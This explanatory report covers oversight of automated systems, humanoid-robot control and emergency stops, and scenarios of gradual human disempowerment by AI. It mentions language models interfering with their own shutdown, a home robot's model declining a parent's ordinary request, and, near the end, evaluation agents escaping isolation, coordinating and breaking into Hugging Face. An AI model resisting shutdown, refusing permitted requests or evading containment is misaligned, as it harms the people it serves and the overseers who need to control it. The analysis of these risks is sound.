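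A reviewer who cannot really influence the result may still be blamed for it, as the operator was in Elish's cases. California's new law requires the notice to a dismissed employee to state that a human corroborated the machine's output. But a manager who had one afternoon to review 200 flagged workers would have about a minute and a half for each, too little time to read a personnel file.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use to assign work, evaluate people or dismiss them. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used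 exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent people from following wrong advice. More time for each case and independent sources of information are more likely to help, but Article 14 sets no minimum for either.

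These duties were due to apply to employment systems from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, which may include some care robots. Before then, employers and hospitals could test whether their reviewers notice mistakes by adding some cases with known errors to the queue, stopping those cases before they affect anyone, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

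## Who operates humanoid robots and who can stop them, 2015 to 2026

A two-legged robot has to keep its balance even while its operator hesitates or loses the connection. The operator therefore cannot put off a decision until the next day, as a manager who doubts a program's assessment of an employee can. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held a public competition designed around this problem.

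### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 had prompted the competition, so the course imitated a damaged industrial site. Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks: driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble, climbing stairs, and completing a surprise task.

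The operators worked out of sight of the course. While a robot was indoors, DARPA interrupted the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time. A second link stayed open but was too slow to carry more than simple commands and a few sensor readings, so an operator could hardly control each joint directly. Typically, the operator marked the valve on a computer model of the scene, reviewed the movement the software proposed, and approved or changed it. The robot's software then carried out the movement and kept the robot upright.

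Many robots still fell. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean institute KAIST, completed all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, partly because it could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, who collected the teams' accounts afterwards, concluded that operator errors were among the biggest threats to the robots' stability. More direct human control would therefore not necessarily have prevented more falls.

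### From an instruction to a movement

Present humanoids divide the work in a similar way, but their software does more of it. Suppose the old woman with the rented robot tells it to take a cup to the kitchen. In a typical design, the following happens:

1. A language model converts her words into a task.
2. A vision-language-action model combines the task with live camera images and produces target positions for the arms and hands, a short stretch of movement at a time.
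3. A balance controller reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body and works out how hard each motor must push, so that the robot shifts its weight if the cup is heavy.
4. The cameras and sensors register the result, and the cycle starts again.

Much of the recent progress has come from models that link words to camera images, according to an AFP report in Mediafax (2026). Engineers train these models on recordings of people performing tasks or steering robots through them. Nobody writes a rule for when the fingers should close, so to change how the robot grips a cup, the manufacturer usually has to collect more examples and retrain the model.

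1X, the maker of the home robot NEO, added another method in January. According to 1X (2026), a "world model" uses a spoken request and the current camera image to generate a video of what the robot might do next. A second model then calculates which movements would produce the scenes in that video. The company says this lets NEO attempt tasks for which it has no recorded examples.

The American maker Figure has published the speeds of its Helix system. The part that handles vision and language updates its output 7 to 9 times a second, a faster network sets new joint targets 200 times a second, and the balance controller in a later version runs 1,000 times a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected. In that time the balance controller makes about 200 adjustments, too many for a person to make by hand.

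People can intervene at some of these stages and not at others:

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The owner, relatives with access, and anyone whose voice the robot accepts | Give, change or withdraw it |
| The permitted tasks and places | The manufacturer and regulators; the owner for rooms | Block cooking, forbid a sale, or close off the bedroom |
| The choice of movement | A remote operator, or an owner with a headset | Replace the model's movements with their own |
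| Balance | The manufacturer, or a supplier of the control software | Change the controller in an update |
| Power to the motors | Anyone who can reach a working switch and knows how to use it | Cut it |

A remote operator therefore has only partial control of the robot. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person in a headset directed all of NEO's movements, yet the robot nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A visitor to the flat has even fewer options. If the robot ignores a spoken request, only the last row of the table lists anything a stranger can do.

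The language model can also reply to a request without carrying it out. Mediafax reproduces a social media post from May 2026 about a mother who asked NEO to yell at her son to do his homework. NEO answered, in effect, that this was her job. The post does not show whether the answer came from the language model alone. If it did, the manufacturer's training influenced how the robot handled a parent's request.

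### How much humanoids do on their own

The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the robot did not complete any task autonomously and that an operator in a headset controlled everything. SMARTmania adds that even with a person in charge, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

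Three months later, 1X claimed that its world model could turn any request into a fully autonomous action. Its video showed NEO packing a lunch box, ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and brushing someone's hair. The company chose what to show and gave no success rate in its announcement. A robot that irons one shirt well in ten attempts could appear in such a video but would be too unreliable for its owner to use. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, has promised more cautiously that NEO would do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first.

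Others in the industry are also cautious. At a robotics conference in Boston in late May, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP that most humanoids on show are remotely controlled or follow very specific routes and tasks. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, said that large-scale, fully autonomous operation was not yet possible because there was too little data. Bi had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic, which makes the admission more credible.

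Viewers often cannot tell who is controlling a robot. In October 2024 Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks and chatting with guests. People did part of this by remote control, and according to SMARTmania, Tesla's head, Elon Musk, did not mention it on stage. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, carried the company's own claim that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label, and five had none. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X.

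By late 2026, humanoids can do some short or well-rehearsed tasks without help, and people still steer them through much of the rest. The evidence does not support a more exact estimate. For that, someone independent would have to put robots in ordinary homes and workplaces and record how often people stepped in and for how long. The duration alone could be misleading, because a robot that needs help for six minutes in every hour runs on its own software 90 per cent of the time, but those six minutes may include everything difficult.

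### How many robots there are, and how many work

Counts of humanoid robots differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics put global sales at 7,000 in 2025, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. The federation excludes consumer and military robots, and counts a machine only if it looks human and operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, though it need not have legs. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) cites a higher figure from Bloomberg. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment newsletter, quotes an even higher one from Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot.

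*Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026) reports an estimate of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 by Smart Analytics Global, and *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) reports one by Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry committee's figure was nearly twice as high, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

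| Who counted | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 sold |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | 13,000 shipped |
| Alex Zhou | 2025 | About 20,000 installed |
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | About 19,100 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | January to June 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped |
| Chinese industry committee | January to June 2026 | Over 40,000 shipped from China alone |

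Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The committee also represents the industry, so it has an interest in a large number. All the counts for 2026 show that shipments are growing fast and that Chinese firms dominate. The two research firms put the increase over the first half of 2025 at roughly threefold to fourfold.

Not every shipped robot is put to work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that research institutes or firms collecting data had bought many of the 2025 robots, and that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant. For comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. Zhou estimates that the humanoids at work number in the low thousands and that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

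The accounts of Agility Robotics, an American maker that listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, show revenue of 174,362 dollars and no robot sales in the first half of the year, according to Nexithon Technologies. The company had commitments for nine facilities, but a customer had confirmed only one deployment. An order for 1,000 robots, worth 300 million dollars, came from a related party, with shipping to begin in 2027. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports.

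Household use is further behind. The first NEOs off the production line in April went to 1X's own laboratory and its internal home tests. SMARTmania reports that buyers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027. Few families have lived with a humanoid, so for now questions about who controls one at home are mostly about contracts and designs.

### What a remote operator does and sees

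1X calls its remote service Expert Mode. An owner can book a session, for example to get the house ready for dinner guests, and gives the operator access to the robot by voice or phone. The operator, who works in the United States, makes the movements for the robot to copy. Recordings of these sessions help train NEO's software to do the housework without an operator.

Two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head show the operator the home from about the eye level of a standing adult. 1X promises to blur any people in view. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table. The owner can close off a room, but then the robot never enters it, even without an operator. An owner who doesn't want a stranger to see her bathroom therefore has to clean it herself or find somebody else to do it.

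BGR reports that defenders of the arrangement compare the remote operator to a housekeeper or electrician, whom people also let into their homes. The comparison is fair in that both involve trusting strangers. But a housekeeper does not normally take away video of the home, and a client can usually find out her name and ask her to come back. With a remote operator, the household deals with the company, which decides who operates the robot.

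The price limits how much of this help 1X can provide. If an operator costs the company 25 dollars an hour, an invented figure, 20 hours of wages would use up the monthly rent of 499 dollars. That would cover about 40 minutes of help a day and leave nothing for the robot. The company therefore has good reason to make NEO more autonomous. Otherwise, it could raise the price, ration the sessions or hire cheaper operators abroad.

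Some of the people who teach robots never operate one. Mediafax reports that companies collect examples of human movement by filming people cooking at home and workers in an Indian textile workshop. The people filmed influence how robots will hold a pan or a piece of cloth, but they do not control where robots use those movements.

### When the robot influences its operator

Tomonori Kubota, Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues at Osaka University tested whether a robot can influence its operator, using an android that a person only partly controlled. They published the result in *Scientific Reports*. According to Discover, 45 participants ranked ten paintings by preference, then watched a live video of the android talking to someone about the paintings. Some participants controlled the android's gestures, some controlled its smile, and some only watched.

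No one controlled the android's speech. The android said it preferred the painting that the participant had ranked sixth. Participants who had operated part of the android's body tended to rank that painting higher the second time. Kubota and colleagues conclude that operating part of a robot brings a person's attitudes closer to those the robot expresses.

Everyone heard the same opinion, including the people who only watched, so something about taking part seems to have made it more persuasive. People who supply the smile for a statement may come to feel that they partly made the statement themselves, much as someone who argues a case in a debate may begin to believe it. The experiment does not establish this explanation. It was also small, with 45 people in three groups, and people's opinions of a sixth-favourite painting may be very easy to change.

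If a company designed shared control so that its language model talked to a customer while an employee moved the robot's arms, the finding suggests that the employee might become less likely to notice bad advice from the model. The company could reduce that risk by having someone who had not operated the robot review the conversation. NEO's operators mostly move objects, and it is unknown whether tasks such as handling laundry through a robot change their opinions.

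### Why cutting the power is not enough

Factories kept people away from dangerous robots. In 1981 a Japanese maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot arm and accidentally set it moving. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), his colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have cut the power, and had to watch until someone managed to switch the arm off. A stop mechanism protects only people who know about it, and guests in a home with a robot will not have had any training.

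The arm stayed in place after it lost power, but a humanoid on two legs needs power to stand. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and quotes a safety engineer, Michele Silva, who warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you".

A rough calculation gives an idea of the danger. An object of mass m whose centre of mass drops by a height h releases the energy

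E = mgh

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For an 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, that is up to about 700 joules, as much as a 36-kilogram sack dropped from two metres. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, and on the same assumption it would release about 265 joules. Its soft covering should also spread the blow, but a frail person could still break a hip.

Safety engineers can stop a machine by cutting the power to its motors at once, by bringing it to rest and then cutting the power, or by bringing it to rest and leaving the power on. Established standards require an emergency stop to end with the power off. A standing humanoid falls if its power is cut immediately. Sitting down or kneeling first takes a few seconds and requires software that still works. If the robot stands still with the power on, it won't fall on anyone, but the people around it still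 depend on the software they were trying to stop.

Makers deal with the problem in different ways. Agility keeps its robots inside a transparent plastic cage at a car parts factory, a version of the old safety fence. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself. Nvidia sells a separate safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot in hazardous conditions. Makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. But only a few thousand humanoids are at work, many of them away from the public, so this is weak evidence that they would be safe in millions of homes.

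### When the connection fails

In August 2026, a humanoid robot being demonstrated at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs, reportedly after its remote connection failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes engineers trying to restrain it and struggling to power it down. Mala Bhargava writes in a column for Mint (2026) that they had to pin the robot to the floor to switch it off.

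These accounts rely largely on a video that spread on social media, and they do not establish the cause. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says the available reports point to a technical malfunction, not to a robot acting independently. The thrashing in the video may have come from a controller designed for a standing robot, which can make large and useless corrections once the robot is on its back, but this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, trained staff were standing nearby and still could not stop the robot at once. According to SlashGear, a Tesla robot also collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its operator disconnected.

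Engineers have to decide in advance what a robot does when it receives no signal. If it is programmed to stop, it may sit down every time the Wi-Fi drops out, perhaps in a doorway or while holding a pot. If it carries on, a wireless stop button won't work when the connection fails. Teams in the DARPA finals faced the same choice because of the 30-second interruptions, but there were no bystanders on the course.

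Bhargava argues that a home robot needs a physical switch that cuts the power that moves it and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software. This would be a sound minimum requirement, and a buyer can ask about it before signing a contract. But the 80-year-old woman may not be able to reach a switch on the robot's back, and if someone cuts the power while the robot is helping her out of a chair, both may fall. She would also need a switch within reach of the chair, a robot that lowers her before it shuts down, and another way to get up afterwards.

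Someone may also deliberately prevent a robot from being stopped. Security researchers have shown that people can take control of some commercially available robots, including humanoids, without the owner's permission. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models had interfered with their own shutdown in computer tests. Researchers disagree about whether a tendency towards self-preservation or conflicting instructions caused this.

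### Standards and law

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It covers any such robot that may fall if it loses power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels, because the experts could not agree on a definition of a humanoid. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that work officially began in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and that they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028.

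Companies will therefore be able to install tens of thousands of humanoids before the standard exists. The standard will apply to industrial robots, so it will not directly settle how a home robot should stop. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation association, said that companies have little choice but to follow a voluntary standard once customers or regulators demand certification. A hospital or an insurer could therefore get companies to follow the standard by requiring certification, without waiting for legislation.

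The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It generally requires an emergency stop, except on machines where one would not reduce the risk. Machines that change their behaviour by learning must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Manufacturers must also protect safety functions against tampering. But the regulation excludes many electrical household appliances that fall under other EU rules, and authorities may have to decide whether a humanoid that folds laundry is one of them.

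Research has similar gaps. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer examined cybersecurity or standards. A standard for falling robots would not protect a household from a stranger who could steer the robot without making it fall.

A state can also stop robots before they reach anyone's home. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related components, citing national security and cybersecurity, according to An ninh Thủ đô. Such a ban may keep out machines that a foreign company could misuse, but it can also make buyers more dependent on the few remaining domestic suppliers. If it covers spare parts, people who already own a Chinese robot may be unable to repair it.

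### Bryson's argument that robots are property

All these ways of steering and stopping a robot lead back to people and organisations, which is what the computer scientist Joanna Bryson would expect. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as property. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she later conceded that nobody can use the word without evoking the history of human slavery. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

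1. People determine a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how it acquires its intelligence.
2. Its actions are therefore the result of human decisions.
3. If people treat the robot as a person, they may blame it for those decisions, or give it time and affection that other people need.
4. They should therefore treat it as a tool and hold its makers and owners responsible.

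She also thought that makers had a duty to build robots that nobody would owe anything to. A maker could, for example, keep a copy of what a robot had learned, so that its owner would have no reason to run into a burning house to save it. Jibo's owners could have used such a copy when the company closed, if they also had software to run it.

The evidence on present humanoids mostly supports her. When NEO folds a towel, an operator in California may be in control, and when it won't cook, 1X's managers are in control. Asking what the robot wants would only distract from these people. But her word "property" suggests a single owner with full control. Someone who pays $20,000 for a NEO owns the motors and the knitted suit but cannot rewrite the balance controller or decide what the next update will remove. Several parties share control of the robot, and the legal owner may have the least.

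Some philosophers object that a future robot might be able to suffer, and that owning it would then be wrong. Bryson answers that people should not build such a robot. This may not be enough if nobody can tell which machines can suffer, or if a company profits from building them anyway. But the objection concerns what people would owe to robots, and a being can suffer, as farm animals do, without controlling anyone.

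A more damaging reply is that asking which people control a robot assumes that some people do. A learned movement may surprise both the maker and the owner, as with Matthias's galloping robot dog, and the balance controller may respond before anyone can react. Wiener described this problem of speed in 1960. The makers may still be responsible because they chose to sell the robot, but that does not give them control while it is falling.

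Bryson is therefore right to look for the people behind a robot, as long as we accept that nobody may be in control. The engineers in Beijing had the right to stop their robot, but they had to hold it down before they could do so.

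## Whether a society could lose control by delegating step by step

The engineers in Beijing could do without their robot once they had switched it off, but a country that used machines to run its hospitals, power stations and police might be unable to switch them off, even if every switch worked, because people would die without them. Several writers have argued that a society could reach this point without a revolt or a coup, through many separate decisions that each looked sensible.

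### The passage Bill Joy quoted

In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a long passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

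The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people. From there it argues:

1. As society's problems become more complex, people let machines make more of the decisions, because the results are better.
2. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide."
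4. The machines are therefore in effective control, although nobody handed them power and they did not seize it.

Samuel Butler had also argued that people might depend on their machines too much to stop them. Kaczynski adds that people would no longer understand the decisions well enough to make them themselves. He describes an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's work.

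Joy tried the passage on his friends. When he raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis calmly answered that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes. But on Kaczynski's account, people would lose control by getting used to each change. Joy himself worried more about technologies that could copy themselves, and The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) criticized sensationalists for seizing on the Kaczynski quotation instead.

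### Why institutions have served people

Kaczynski does not explain why governments and companies that now more or less look after people would stop doing so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
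3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

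People matter to the economy as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge of every decision to fall behind those that don't. They also expect firms to stop training people for jobs that machines may soon do, which would make those people easier to replace.

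People could grow richer while losing control. In an invented example, people direct 90 per cent of all spending and AI systems direct the rest. If people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and the whole economy by 10 per cent, then after 20 years people spend 49 per cent more than before but direct only 20 per cent of the total. After 40 years they direct 4 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, predicted that robot industries would do this, though he thought taxes could support people in comfort for a long while.

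States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights. It also limits what rulers can do, since police officers can refuse an order and soldiers may turn on a government that mistreats their families. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, rulers would have less reason to listen to citizens.

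The usual comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses it to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to serve their citizens. But the paper overstates the case when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich countries whose rulers spend heavily on their subjects, though most Saudis have no power to vote those rulers out. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. This supports the argument for acting early, and it also shows that a government with another source of income can keep answering to voters.

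Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became training data. Another company's model later slipped into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

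Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto the second. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on their taxes. By Emerson's formula, both changes would increase the government's power over them.

The historical part of this argument is plausible but incomplete. Rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, who seldom work or fight. Pensioners do vote, and their children would object if the payments stopped. Law, family feeling and the vote therefore also protect people, but it is uncertain how long these protections would last if nobody needed the voters' work.

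### Dependence that feeds on itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process with more emphasis on speed. AI systems start with emails and office tasks, then manage projects, departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, and its human supervisors are too slow. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to do the work themselves. The result resembles the power grid, which a country owns and controls but cannot switch off without enormous harm. Armed forces face the same pressure, since an army without AI might lose to one that has it.

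A household that loses a skill can hire someone who still has it, but a whole society cannot. Suppose 200 care homes use lifting robots, and each plans to call the same agency for 20 extra carers if its robots fail. The agency has 500 carers, so each plan would work if only one home needed help. If a faulty update stops the robots in all 200 homes on the same night, the homes will need 4,000 carers.

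In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can still reverse a delegation in practice, whatever their formal rights. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, but no workable way to carry on afterwards. The paper lists six things that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can find the process causing the trouble, observe what it does, get someone with authority to act, isolate the process, manage without it for a while, and fall back on something independent. The paper contains no measurements, so it provides questions for an inspector to ask but no estimate of how any country would do.

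The paper also calls a loss of control permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Depending on machines, or even losing influence for years, isn't enough. The 200 care homes would have a terrible night, but they could hire and train carers over the following year. The loss would last only if something kept preventing them from doing so, such as competitors who undercut any home with human staff, or a government that no longer cared.

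### What capable robots would add

Kulveit and colleagues mention autonomous military units but do not discuss humanoids. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss humanoids mainly as machines that a hostile AI might hack to gain a physical foothold. The claims below about robots and gradual delegation are therefore inferences from their arguments.

Software can draft a law or plan a delivery, but by itself it cannot replace a burnt-out transformer, unload a ship or arrest anyone. The people who do this work can stop doing it. If the technicians at a data centre walk out, its AI systems will eventually fail. A ruler who replaced every civil servant with software would still need police officers, prison guards and electricians, and would have to keep enough of them content.

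Robots that could do this work reliably would remove that leverage. The humans in Čapek's *R.U.R.* are in a similar position, with nothing left to withhold from robots that hold both the jobs and the weapons. Robots without a human shape, such as drones and automated cranes, can already replace some workers. A capable humanoid would matter more because it could use the same stairs, tools and vehicles as people, so an employer could replace workers without rebuilding the site.

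Human workers would not lose leverage at the same rate as they lost jobs. If robots did 95 per cent of the work at a power station and only a few technicians could do the rest, those technicians could shut it down and might earn very high wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. High pay for electricians would therefore be weak evidence that human labour was safe. The turning point would come when robots could also repair robots and run the factories that supply their parts.

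Robots would make some people more independent. A disabled man who can get out of bed with a robot's help no longer has to accept whatever hours a care agency offers. But if the agency closes because most of its clients have robots, he will depend on the robot instead.

### Whether owners would hold the power

If machines did all the work but still obeyed their owners, the owners would be in control, and the danger would be oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in a few hands, but they doubt that owners could supervise AI that worked so fast and on such a scale. They also cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

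That example shows that owning capital does not guarantee lasting power, but the landowners lost to other people. To show that owners as a group had lost control, one would need to find that competitors would ruin them if they made their companies do something unprofitable. A monopolist or a dictator would be much freer to choose. For everyone else, it might make little difference at first whether owners kept control, since an unemployed clerk has no more say under an oligarch than under an automated economy. It could matter later, because an oligarch can be persuaded, frightened or overthrown, and eventually dies.

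### Work that people might keep

People may keep jobs even if machines do everything better. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power will remain limited, so it will be most profitable to use it where AI's lead over people is greatest and leave other work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI system writes 50 times as much computer code per hour as a person, but only five times as many letters to hospital patients. The person has a comparative advantage in letters. If she writes two letters an hour and the machine writes ten, the machine can do her hour's work in 12 minutes, so a hospital will pay her at most the price of 12 minutes of machine time. If machine time costs 100 dollars an hour, that is 20 dollars. If it falls to 5 dollars an hour, she still has her comparative advantage, but the hospital will pay her at most one dollar an hour,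 which is too little to live on.

Smith's argument therefore holds as long as demand keeps computing expensive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz to describe the opposite possibility, in which AI multiplies so fast that human wages no longer cover basic needs. Even the 20-dollar job gives the worker little leverage, because at that wage the hospital would do equally well with the machine and loses nothing if she goes on strike.

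### Whether voters would object

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that their feedback loops all run one way, each making the next loss more likely. He argues that in real societies, people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may decline to walk through.

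Jedlička adds that expectations alone can change events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over might strike, elect a party that bans it or start a conflict, long before any machine can do what they fear. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity". He thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from advanced AI.

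Others doubt that people would notice in time. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they would experience the change as wanting something new and would see nothing to vote against. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections continue and representatives approve AI systems' recommendations, but those systems hold the real power.

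Jedlička is right that the scenario gives opposition too small a role. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mostly as something that an AI-equipped state could predict and suppress. California's law on automated dismissals and China's rules on emotional dependence show that very different governments will still restrict machines. But his criticism does not make the outcome unlikely, because opposition can fail. People can also protest in favour of the machines, as Moxie's owners did to keep their robots running.

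The argument about hidden cultural change has a different weakness, which is that it cannot be disproved if we take protest as evidence that people care and silence as evidence that AI has changed what they want. A fair test would have to compare people's views before and after heavy use of AI with those of similar people who used it little, and ask both groups how they felt about any change.

### Machines that take people's side

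AI systems might also help people keep control. A system that served a citizen well could read a 900-page bill for her, warn her what she was giving up and negotiate on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such delegates, but they argue that it is not enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. For example, an insurer's system could cut costs and a ministry's system could speed up decisions, both as intended, and together they could leave a patient with nobody to appeal to.

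A good delegate would also have to survive in the market. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with Claude that risked weakening their own judgement. A delegate that told its owner to make up her own mind might lose customers to one that decided for her. They connect their findings to the larger scenario by suggesting that if teams of people and AI are more productive than people working alone, they could take over important work even if they express the people's values less well.

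The objection succeeds if people can get systems that represent their considered interests and that have some influence over companies and governments. If a system can only advise a citizen who has no bargaining power, it will describe her situation accurately but do little to change it.

### How far delegation has gone by October 2026

Most companies are adopting AI gradually. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. If automation were already ruining firms that kept people in charge, that share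 should be rising.

The companies that make AI are delegating work much faster. Reuters reported in September that, by Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models lead 26 per cent of the work of developing its next models, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact number deserves caution. This work is easy to delegate because it consists largely of code and experiments on computers, and the people doing it know the tools best.

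Physical work is the furthest behind. Only a few thousand humanoids do regular jobs, and people still steer many of them through difficult tasks. Governments and companies still need people for physical work as much as they ever did, and the inference about robots and leverage concerns a future that may be many years away.

An incident this year also tested whether developers can stop their AI agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed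 the break-in.

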